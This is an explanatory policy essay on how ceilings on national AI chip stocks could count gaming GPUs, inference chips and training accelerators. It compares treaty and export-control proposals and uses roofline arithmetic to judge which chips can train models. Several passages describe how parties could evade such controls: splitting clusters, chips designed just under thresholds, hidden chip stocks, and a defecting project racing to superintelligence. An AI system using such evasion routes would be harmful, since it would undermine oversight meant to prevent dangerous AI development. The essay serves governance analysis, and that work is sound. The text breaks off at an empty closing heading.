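# Counting Inference Chips, Consumer Graphics Cards and Training Chips Under Limits on AI Chip Stocks

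## What a chip-stock ceiling counts

A chip-stock ceiling is a limit on the total AI computing hardware that a country or company may hold. It is a form of compute governance, the branch of AI policy that works through the hardware used to build and run AI systems. Hardware appeals to policymakers partly because so few firms make it. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, one company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Anyone who drafts a ceiling has to decide which chips count towards the total. It would clearly include the processors in a large AI data centre and exclude the chip in a washing machine, but a lot of hardware falls between the two.

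### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI models quickly. A matrix is a table of numbers, and a modern AI model consists largely of very big matrices. Their entries, called weights, determine how the model turns an input into an output. Multiplying matrices takes a vast number of small multiplications and additions. Most of these can run in parallel, and an accelerator does many thousands at once. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from chips for drawing computer graphics. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

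Training means computing a model's weights. The developer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired result, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The long first stage, on a large and general body of data, is called pre-training. The next stage, post-training, often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the developer adjusts the weights to favour those that score well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers both stages by defining a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning.

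Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The weights stay fixed. Every reply from a chatbot is a piece of inference.

Training and inference both consist mainly of matrix multiplication, and one chip can often do both. NVIDIA advertises its H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, for both on the same product page. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes how developers use their fleets of chips for research, training and serving customers. A count of hardware therefore measures what the holder could do with the chips, whatever they are being used for on the day of the count.

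### Stock, cluster, sales and training run

A government or treaty body can set limits at several points, and a limit on total stock is easy to confuse with the others.

A limit on cluster size restricts how many chips may work together in one place or over one fast network. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips must sit in a monitored facility. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed that threshold. A thousand clusters of 16 H100s, each on its own site with no fast link to the others, would not exceed it, but a stock ceiling would count all 16,000 chips.

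A limit on yearly sales restricts how many chips a country can add each year, but its total can keep growing. If a country imports the equivalent of 50,000 H100s a year and scraps nothing, it has 250,000 after five years. Under a stock ceiling of 50,000, a country that had reached the ceiling would have to retire an old chip for every new one of the same speed.

The limit on a single training run applies to use. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Stock and training run are linked by simple multiplication:

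operations in a run = number of chips × peak operations per second of each × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. Running continuously, 16 of them would need two years to reach 10^24 operations at full peak, or five years at 40 per cent of peak, which is why the drafters regard unmonitored clusters of that size as too slow for a forbidden run. Under a stock ceiling of 100,000 H100s, a holder that put all of them on one job at 40 per cent of peak would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, some 300 times the proposed limit of 10^24. A stock ceiling therefore bounds the largest run a party could attempt, but any generous ceiling would still allow runs that a training limit would forbid.

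The treatment of small chips also matters more under a national ceiling on stock than under a limit on clusters. Scher and colleagues note that individuals very rarely own more than 16 H100s' worth of hardware, so a gaming computer never reaches their cluster limit and they need no special clause for gaming cards. They also draw no sharp line between AI chips and other chips. Their proposal covers any cluster that is fast enough and that its owner could configure for training or running AI. A national ceiling has no minimum cluster size, so five million gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, add up to the equivalent of half a million H100s, even if no two of them ever work together.

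A stock ceiling also needs a rule for deciding who holds each chip. Epoch AI separates the computing power a developer uses from what it owns, since developers rent much of what they use. A limit on company holdings that counted only the chips a company owns would miss a firm that rents everything.

### The units

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to work. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by late 2025, but those chips supplied over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use.

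The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition, multiplication or other arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. Training limits are usually set in FLOP, but a ceiling on hardware needs a measure of speed.

A chip's speed in FLOP/s means little unless the precision of the numbers is also given. A chip can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed. A seller could therefore double or halve a chip's stated speed by quoting it at a different precision.

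US export officials met this difficulty with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies the speed by the length of the numbers. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

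MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. By industry convention this counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, "2 × MacTOPS" is the speed on the datasheet. The bureau gives the example of a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, which has a TPP of 4,800 at either precision. If the TPP differs between precisions, the highest TPP counts.

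For the H100, the listed speed must be halved before doing the sum. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits for the standard data-centre version, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers in a matrix are zero. According to a footnote in an early datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), speeds are half as high without sparsity. The export rule uses the figure for dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing. Half of 1,979 is about 989, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. The 8-bit figure gives nearly the same result, since half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

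Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its relevant area in square millimetres. The relevant area includes only logic parts made with modern (non-planar) transistors, so separate memory chips in the same package do not count. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 6 if that area is 400 square millimetres and 3 if it is 800. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and manufacturing methods get more speed from less silicon and usually use less energy for the same work. Density helps to sort chips into classes, but it cannot be the unit of a ceiling because, unlike TPP, it cannot be meaningfully added across chips.

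Most discussions of large stocks use a more intuitive unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100 chips that would match the hardware's processing speed. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,824. The web version of the draft, on the site of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, rounds these figures to 990 trillion and 15,840. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, compares chips at 8 bits instead. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the choice of precision seldom matters much, because speed usually rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that in January 2026 the organisation put the world's cumulative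 total at more than 15 million.

That total depends on what Epoch AI chose to count. It includes Amazon's Inferentia, an accelerator named for inference, but excludes Nvidia's gaming GPUs and self-driving-car chips. Leaving those out is a reasonable way to keep a statistical project manageable, but a treaty that used the same list would exempt every gaming card.

All these units are also based on theoretical peak speed, which Epoch AI calls an imperfect proxy for real performance. Scher and colleagues judge that operations per second matter more than any other property of a chip, but their cluster limit also includes a test for total memory, which is missing from the web version. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security likewise set limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory. Two chips with equal TPP can differ considerably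 in how useful they are for training a model, and much of the argument for treating some chips leniently relies on that difference.

### Full count, discount, exemption and sub-limit

Suppose a country has agreed to a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It holds 80,000 in data-centre accelerators, and its residents own 300,000 gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, which makes another 30,000. The figures are invented. Whether the country complies depends on the treatment of the cards:

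- **Full count.** Every chip counts at its measured speed, so the stock is 110,000 and the country must shed 10,000.
- **Discount.** The cards count at less than full weight, say one half, so the stock is 95,000 and there is room for 5,000 more.
- **Exemption.** The cards do not count, so the stock is 80,000, and residents may buy as many more as they like.
- **Separate sub-limit.** The cards have a ceiling of their own, say 25,000, and the country is 5,000 over it although its accelerators are well inside the main limit.

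The first three differ only in the weight they give a class of chip in the calculation. Each class contributes its number of chips times the speed of each chip in H100-equivalents times the class's weight, and the counted stock is the sum of these contributions. The weight is 1 under a full count, 0 under an exemption, and between 0 and 1 under a discount.

The weight also determines how far the real stock can exceed the stated one. A holder that filled the whole ceiling with chips at half weight would own 200,000 H100-equivalents under a limit of 100,000; at a weight of one tenth, it would own a million. If a class of chips is exempt, its stock has no upper bound. A sub-limit caps each class no matter what its chips turn out to be useful for, but it requires verifying a second count.

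### The hardware in dispute

Nobody proposes to leave out the H100 or its successors. The argument concerns hardware of three kinds.

Consumer GPUs, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, are graphics cards designed and marketed for personal computers rather than data centres. People buy them for games, video editing and design, but they share much of their technology with data-centre accelerators. US export rules already treat chips outside the data-centre market more lightly. According to CSET, officials consider whether the designer built in data-centre features, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and how it advertises the product.

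Designers have slowed some data-centre chips to meet export rules. CSET records that Nvidia and others legally developed chips just below the 2022 US thresholds to keep selling in China. A ceiling that used an export threshold to define an AI chip would not count chips designed to fall below it.

The remaining group is chips designed for inference. Besides Inferentia, it includes Groq's LPU, which keeps its working memory on the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the LPU has no high-bandwidth memory, the separate fast memory that most accelerators use, yet moves data about fifteen times as fast as Nvidia's B200. A ranking of chips by high-bandwidth memory would score the LPU at zero.

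"Inference chip" can mean either an inference-oriented chip or an inference-only chip. An inference-oriented chip has a design or specifications that favour inference, whether or not it can also train. An inference-only chip cannot in practice train large models, and few if any chips on sale clearly meet that description. The opposite of inference-only is training-capable, which describes any chip that in feasible numbers can carry out a large training run at tolerable cost, whatever its maker built it for.

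If the disputed chips are training-capable in that sense, leaving them out of the count would let a party stay within its ceiling on paper while buying enough chips for a large training run. If they are not, counting them would bring gaming computers, design studios and firms that only run finished models into an arms-control inventory, and inspectors would have to find millions of extra devices for little gain.

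## Proposals to exempt or discount some chips

Several published proposals already determine, explicitly or by default, how gaming cards and inference chips would be treated. Most limit something other than a country's total chip stock, so anyone drafting a stock limit has to adapt their rules.

### The draft agreement's cluster limit

Under the treaty text that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. The text defines AI chips broadly, as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI computation, including both training and inference. It names GPUs, TPUs and NPUs (the small AI processors in many phones and laptops). The definition may also cover hardware built for another purpose, if a user can effectively repurpose it. An inference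 chip therefore has the same status as an H100. A gaming card probably does too, because it is a GPU, although the text leaves the exact wording to a future annex.

Under the draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, a set of AI chips becomes a "covered chip cluster" if it exceeds either 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The memory test is meant to stop covert training spread over many small sites. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner networks them to work together. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so two neighbours with gaming computers do not form a cluster by accident.

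Smaller sets of chips may stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them into a larger cluster, moves them between sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for forbidden training. Governments would make reasonable efforts to watch sales for signs of new clusters, and the drafters have suggested limiting that duty to sales above one H100-equivalent.

Gaming computers stay below the limit only because each household owns so few. A company with a roomful of gaming cards would exceed it, as would one with inference chips equivalent to 17 H100s. One of the drafters, replying to readers online, guessed that the best consumer cards are less than ten times slower than an H100. The drafter also tentatively expected the treaty's technical body to classify Nvidia's desktop cards for AI work as AI chips.

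A stock ceiling that counted only the chips in covered clusters would exempt small holders, regardless of chip type. Manufacturers would gain nothing by relabelling a product, but holders could avoid the ceiling by splitting up their chips. The draft therefore forbids parties from breaking up or concealing chips to bring a cluster below the limit.

### Plan A's consumer rule

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A. The plan calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It is written as a scenario, but the AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

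The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but is not a listed author, summarises how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. The plan estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

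Alexander writes in a reply to critics, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), that Plan A mainly regulates AI chips and leaves ordinary phones and computers unregulated at first. He offers price as a rough guide, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and a cheaper device cannot contain one. This guide doesn't settle whether a $2,000 graphics card would be regulated.

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and considers a secret project on that scale implausible today. Governments would step in if the output of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They could introduce cap-and-trade, in which the state fixes a total, issues permits for it and lets companies trade them. They could instead require consumer chips that cannot train AI, or combine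 the two by capping ordinary chips and leaving redesigned ones unlimited. Alexander expects output to reach that threshold in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, and sooner if AI sets off an economic boom.

Under a stock ceiling, this measure would be an exemption that later becomes a sub-limit, with redesigned chips still exempt. Its trigger depends on yearly output, whereas a ceiling applies to all the chips people own. If devices last about five years, the stock takes about five years to catch up with a doubling of output, which gives regulators some warning. Alexander also describes the measure as a tax that would hold demand at roughly 2034 levels until redesigned chips are ready. But a tax fixes the price and lets the quantity vary, so only a cap guarantees that a country stays under a given number of chips.

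One unpersuaded reader feared never being able to buy a useful home computer again, and another argued that AI chips, unlike enriched uranium, are only optimised versions of things that billions of people already own. Defenders answered that governments can restrict the optimised versions and leave the rest alone. They conceded that companies would push against the boundary as soon as it existed, so they wanted a wide safety margin.

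### Exclusions in verification research

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure for checking that nobody is carrying out an oversized training run. Inspectors locate AI computing hardware, exclude facilities that could not support such a run, and then check what the remaining ones are doing. They could exclude facilities that have only a few AI chips, or whose chips do not count as AI chips under a definition like the one in US export controls.

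Scher and Thiergart's study elsewhere lists inference-only chips among the technologies whose development should start early because they will take years. Such chips would extend the same logic to whole data centres that serve customers, because inspectors would not need to examine the use of chips that cannot train models. But Scher and Thiergart treat this as a research goal and do not propose exempting chips now on sale. Under their procedure, inspectors locate the AI chips before excluding any facility, so they could still count those chips in a national total even if they never audited their use.

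Distributed training, in which several sites train one model over long-distance links, weakens the scheme. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and that a government cheating on a treaty would have reason to train this way. Inspectors might then have to watch quite small data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which detection methods would still work as the hardware needed for a violation shrinks. They analyze only AI accelerators and leave to further research whether someone could break an agreement with consumer GPUs or ordinary processors. They do expect better methods of training over slow links to make violations possible on consumer GPUs, so their narrow scope does not imply that gaming cards are safe.

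### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US AI Diffusion Rule came closer to imposing a national quota than any of these proposals. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025 and withdrew it that May, just before exporters had to comply. The rule divided the world into close allies, countries under US arms embargo, and everyone else. Each country in the last group could have received about 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The rule limited exports, so it did not count chips already in the country.

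Small orders did not count against a country's allocation. Each buyer could import up to about 26.9 million TPP, or 1,700 H100s, a year this way. Thirty buyers at that limit would have imported more in one year than the country's three-year allocation. The exemption suited universities and hospitals, but how much a government could use it to get more chips depended on how well officials could spot buyers acting together.

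An older provision exempted some gaming chips. US controls do not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800, about 30 per cent of an H100's, if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The allocations applied only to controlled chips, so gaming cards below that threshold did not count towards them.

### Explicit rules and silence

| Scheme | What it limits | Consumer cards | Inference chips |
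|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement (2025) | Clusters outside monitored sites | Full count in a large cluster, otherwise free | Same as other AI chips |
| Plan A (2026) | AI chips, through supply control and audits | Free at first, with a possible cap later | No separate rule in Alexander's account |
| Scher and Thiergart's procedure (2024) | Large training runs | Outside scrutiny if not classed as AI chips | A goal for research |
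| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Exports to each country | Free below a TPP of 4,800 | Full count if controlled |

Only Plan A and the Diffusion Rule make an explicit exception for consumer hardware. The draft agreement's size limit has much the same effect for households. None of the proposals has an explicit exemption for inference chips that would apply to a product on sale today.

If a scheme does not mention a class of chip, whether those chips count depends on how the limit is defined. A limit on operations per second that applies to all hardware counts them at full speed, while a limit that applies only to a list of named accelerators does not count them. Koopmanschap and Barten collect the thresholds from eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. One proposal would prohibit processing speeds above 10^19 operations per second (about 10,000 H100s), and another would prohibit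 speeds above 10^20 (about 100,000 H100s). None of the thresholds in Koopmanschap and Barten's list varies with the class of chip.

Neither that collection nor any of the schemes described here includes a numerical discount, such as counting a gaming card at one half of its speed or an inference chip at one tenth. The schemes so far either count a chip fully or exempt it, sometimes with a size or speed limit, so anyone writing a discount into a ceiling will have to derive the weight from scratch.

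### The argument in five claims

These writers have different treaties in mind, but the case for leaving chips out of a stock ceiling needs the same five claims:

1. The ceiling exists to limit large training runs.
2. The exempted chips would add little to such a run.
3. Inspectors can tell the exempted chips from the others.
4. The dividing line still works after manufacturers start designing products around it.
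5. Counting every chip would cost too much for what it gains.

There would be little reason to exempt any chips if counting them were little burden. If any of the other claims is false, the exemption allows some of what the ceiling was meant to prevent. The claims about purpose and burden can largely be judged from the proposals, but judging how much the exempted chips add to training, and whether the classes of chip stay distinct, requires evidence about hardware and how chipmakers behave.

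### Whether training is the only concern

Scher and colleagues give the clearest defence of focusing on training. Someone has to train a dangerous model before anyone can run it, so a treaty that stops the training in time can leave people free to use the models they already have. Under their proposal, inspectors would first determine whether a facility's chips are running existing models or training new ones. On this view, a large stock of inference chips is harmless because the models available to run on them are harmless.

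The drafters make this conditional on the halt coming early enough. If a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or that could automate much of AI research, they would have governments control inference as well as training, which they warn would be more invasive than anything in their draft. Scher and Thiergart focus on large pre-training runs, partly because a run's size is sometimes a proxy for risk, but they also say that future agreements may need to focus on inference or post-training.

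In the world Plan A describes, that condition no longer holds. In Alexander's summary, by the mid-2030s companies have trained AIs to about the level of the best human minds and run millions to billions of copies in monitored data centres. The copies do most white-collar work, cure diseases and study how to make more advanced AI safe. Nearly all the benefit comes from running models, and a party that cheated could use the same capacity.

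Plan A treats hidden chips as dangerous in proportion to their number. It calculates that a government that concealed 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. More hidden chips would shorten the wait. Epoch AI's figure for the world total in January 2026 is 15 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5 per cent of that is 225,000. It would take 2.25 million gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, to match that raw speed. The cards would be much less useful for reaching an intelligence explosion if they cannot work together efficiently, but exempting them relies on that inefficiency.

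Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that under Plan A, companies and countries will accumulate computing power during the 2030s, along with software techniques that they have discovered but are not allowed to use. The essay compares both to dry tinder. A project that defected could apply the banned techniques to its existing chips and, by the essay's estimate, might have superintelligence within a week. The automated researchers doing this work would run on inference, so a stock of inference chips could speed up the intelligence explosion even if it contributed nothing to pre-training.

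Using AI models also creates less exotic dangers. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, propaganda and large cyberattacks among the risks of advanced AI. A government that already has a suitable model can do all of these without training another. With ten times the inference capacity, it can read roughly ten times as many intercepted messages or run ten times as many copies of a hacking program.

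A ceiling may also be meant to keep the parties roughly equal. According to Alexander, Plan A includes a common limit on computing power and predicts about ten AI companies with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035, spread over three to six countries. Inference chips earn revenue and do useful work, so exempting them would let one company or country pull ahead without any increase in its official total.

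Restricting access to model weights partly answers the objection, because a chip's owner cannot run a model without its weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing weights so that they cannot leave a closely watched data centre, and under Plan A the most capable models stay inside guarded sites. An exempted chip elsewhere could then run only weaker or openly released models. However, a national ceiling is meant to bind governments, and this safeguard works less well against a government that owns the data centre, the weights and the exempted chips than against thieves and small groups.

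The claim that a ceiling exists to limit training is therefore reasonable if the treaty is signed before anyone has trained a dangerous model, but weak if it is signed later. Under a later treaty, an inference chip should count at close to its full value. The case for exempting gaming cards is also weaker then, because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange data and spreading work across scattered machines reduces efficiency less for inference than for training. However, the largest models may not fit in one card's memory.

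### What it would cost to count personal computers

If a country applied the draft agreement's rules for covered clusters to every gaming card, its government would have to submit a register of the cards' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. A country with 300,000 gaming cards would file about 1.2 million entries a year. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before selling an old card. A broken card would still count until officials certified its destruction.

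Nobody proposes this, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers. They also consider such monitoring morally undesirable, whether or not it would work. A register of home computers would record the names and addresses of people who own powerful machines. To check it, inspectors would have to enter homes or install monitoring software on private machines, which hold correspondence and medical and financial records unrelated to AI.

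Even professional hardware is hard to find, which suggests how much of this intrusion a full count would need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them, and estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. Satellites can usually identify a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features from outside. A single gaming computer can't be identified from outside, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, owners' statements and searches.

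Alexander thinks people exaggerate the burden of regulating AI chips. He compares Plan A with US rules on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections without the country becoming a police state. He roughly estimates that the chip industry would move from the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile for regulatory annoyance, and that prices might rise by a few per cent. He also points out that rules the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 already require chipmakers to check their customers and submit chips to outside laboratories for testing.

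Alexander's comparison is fair for factories and data centres, which are few and belong to large companies, but it is less reassuring for personal computers. American pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that doctors can consult, so the system records individual patients. If governments treated graphics cards the same way, they would build the register of private buyers that Plan A avoids. Alexander's low estimate of the cost therefore depends on leaving out consumer hardware.

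Governments could estimate the national stock of gaming cards more cheaply by asking manufacturers how many they had sold in each country and subtracting an allowance for scrapped ones. Owners would not have to register. The estimate would be imprecise, because people resell cards, carry them across borders and keep them for unpredictable periods. In a hypothetical country with 50 million gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, an error of 10 per cent would amount to 500,000 H100-equivalents, five times a national ceiling of 100,000. Rival governments that distrusted each other could not use such an estimate to settle a dispute over compliance.

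Sales records are better suited to a limit on new consumer chips, such as Plan A's cap-and-trade. Officials would have to audit a few manufacturers, and buyers would notice only the price. The claim that counting costs too much is therefore a sound objection to registering or inspecting personal computers, but a much weaker argument for ignoring them altogether. An approximate count of sales would intrude on nobody and would show whether the exempt stock was growing quickly.

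An exemption creates ongoing work, because someone must decide which products qualify and watch for bulk buyers who use exempt cards to build a data centre. Regulators can handle doubtful cases more easily if they record the chips first, since they can delete an entry later but may be unable to find a chip that nobody recorded.

The risk of leaving consumer hardware out also grows as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate, to about 5 H100s after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Six gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, would reach the third-year limit. The drafters propose to slow the trend by banning research towards superintelligence. They admit that such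 a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea, but prefer it to a world in which ordinary computers become dangerous and governments try to monitor them.

Readers of Plan A debated the same problem in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One warned that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted limits on spreading such knowledge. Others replied that Plan A already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress depends on large amounts of computing power. A participant who had worked on the project preferred a variant that lets algorithms advance and relies on heavy restrictions on the supply of chips, which he thought would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. Chip limits would be the main restraint on AI development under that variant, so exempting a class of chips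 that proved useful for training would do more damage.

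## What suits a chip to training or to inference

Exempting inference chips from a ceiling makes sense only if they are bad at training. How well a chip trains models depends mainly on four physical properties: its arithmetic speed, its memory capacity, how quickly it reads that memory, and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. The number formats it supports and the software available for it also matter. Training and inference need all of these in different proportions, but one of the two stages of inference makes much the same demands on a chip as training.

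### Reading a prompt and producing an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a prompt, the chip first processes all the prompt's tokens together, in a stage called prefill. In the next stage, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill and decode differ in how many tokens the chip processes each time it fetches a weight from memory. For each token, the chip does one multiply-accumulate step with the weight, which counts as two operations. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes. In prefill, the chip fetches the weight once and uses it for every token in the prompt, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens gives 4,000 operations for two bytes, or 2,000 operations per byte. In decode for a single user, the chip uses the weight for one token and has to fetch it again for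 the next, because a large model's weights don't fit in the small memory beside a GPU's arithmetic circuits. That gives one operation per byte, the figure in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode. Measurements in two papers support this. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) compared the H100 with Intel's Gaudi 2 and found that prefill speed depended mainly on how fast each chip multiplied matrices. The H100 was up to twice as fast on a model with eight billion weights. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) varied the clock speed of an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Lowering the clock speed slowed prefill, but memory limited the matrix calculations in single-user decode at any clock speed.

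Training resembles prefill in that the chip processes long stretches of text at once and reuses each weight for thousands of tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, compared with two in inference, because the chip also has to work out how the weight should change. Arithmetic speed is typically the bottleneck in training, while memory bandwidth usually is in inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

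Companies that serve many users can make decode more like training by handling requests in batches. With 50 users in a batch, the chip uses each fetched weight 50 times, which gives about 50 operations per byte. But each conversation needs its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens. Users generally can't share these caches, so long conversations fill the memory and keep decode dependent on bandwidth.

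### The roofline rule

Engineers summarise these limits in the roofline rule, named after the shape of its graph:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A chip is in balance at the number of operations per byte that makes the two terms equal. Below that number, the arithmetic circuits are idle while data arrives from memory, and above it the memory is idle while the circuits finish their work.

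NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the standard H100. The chip's dense 16-bit speed is about 989 trillion operations per second, so it must do about 295 operations per byte read from memory (989 ÷ 3.35) to reach that peak. Decode for one user does one operation per byte, so it can reach at most 3.35 trillion operations per second, about a third of one per cent of the peak.

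The H20 is a related chip that Nvidia slowed to meet US export limits. IFP gives its 8-bit speed as 296 trillion operations per second, which implies 148 trillion at 16 bits. Its reported memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, higher than the H100's. The H20 therefore balances at 148 ÷ 4, or 37 operations per byte.

At one operation per byte, the H20 is about 19 per cent faster than the H100, because only bandwidth matters. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) gave a similar figure before the launch, reporting that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. The two chips are equally fast at about 44 operations per byte. Above 295, where training normally takes place, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

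A buyer can close that gap by spending more, since about seven H20s match one H100's peak. IFP uses a price of $11,500 for an H20, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. At those prices, the same computing power costs roughly two and a half to three times as much in H20s, not counting the extra electricity and networking. A company that could buy H100s would avoid that expense, but a government that wanted to train a forbidden model with uncounted chips might accept it.

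### How current chips compare

The roofline rule applies to any chip with a published speed and bandwidth. Makers often quote newer chips' speeds only at 8 or 4 bits, so the last column of the table scales each speed to 16 bits, as TPP does, before dividing by bandwidth. The result is roughly how many tokens a chip must process with each weight it fetches before arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

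| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Balance, scaled to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 989 at 16 bits | 295 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 989 at 16 bits | 206 |
| H20 | 96 (reported) | 4.0 (reported) | 148 at 16 bits | 37 |
| B30A (unreleased, estimated) | 144 (reported) | about 4 | about 1,125 at 16 bits | about 280 |
| B200 | 192 | 8 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 281 |
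| Rubin (2026 flagship) | 288 | 22 | 50,000 at 4 bits (claimed) | about 570 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 32 | 1.8 | about 210 at 16 bits | about 117 |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | 216 | 6.5 | 12,600 at 4 bits | 483 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 288 | 8.6 | 10,100 at 4 bits | 294 |
| AWS Inferentia2 (inference) | 34 | 0.88 | 190 at 16 bits | 216 |
| Groq 3 LPU (inference) | 0.5 | 150 | 1,200 at 8 bits (reported) | 4 |

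The figures for the H200 and B200 come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists Rubin's speed as a claim by Nvidia, and Rubin's bandwidth comes from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*. Nvidia proposed the B30A for China, but the US government declined to approve it in 2025. IFP puts its performance at about half that of the B300, an upgraded B200. Its bandwidth is derived from *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), which gives the H200 20 per cent more. The gaming card's speed assumes that the chip keeps running sums at 32 bits, as training usually requires. Scaling from 4 bits probably overstates the speed of the newest chips, since some of them more than double in speed when the numbers get half as long.

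Most of the chips in the table, whatever purpose their makers sell them for, balance between about 200 and 600. Google's inference chip has almost the same balance as the H100, which developers have used to train many leading models. Amazon's Inferentia2 is close to the H200. The balance also varies widely between versions of the H100. The version that plugs into an ordinary server slot balances at about 378, and *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates 214 for another version, the H100 NVL. Only the H20 and the Groq chip are far below the rest.

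### Memory capacity and links between chips

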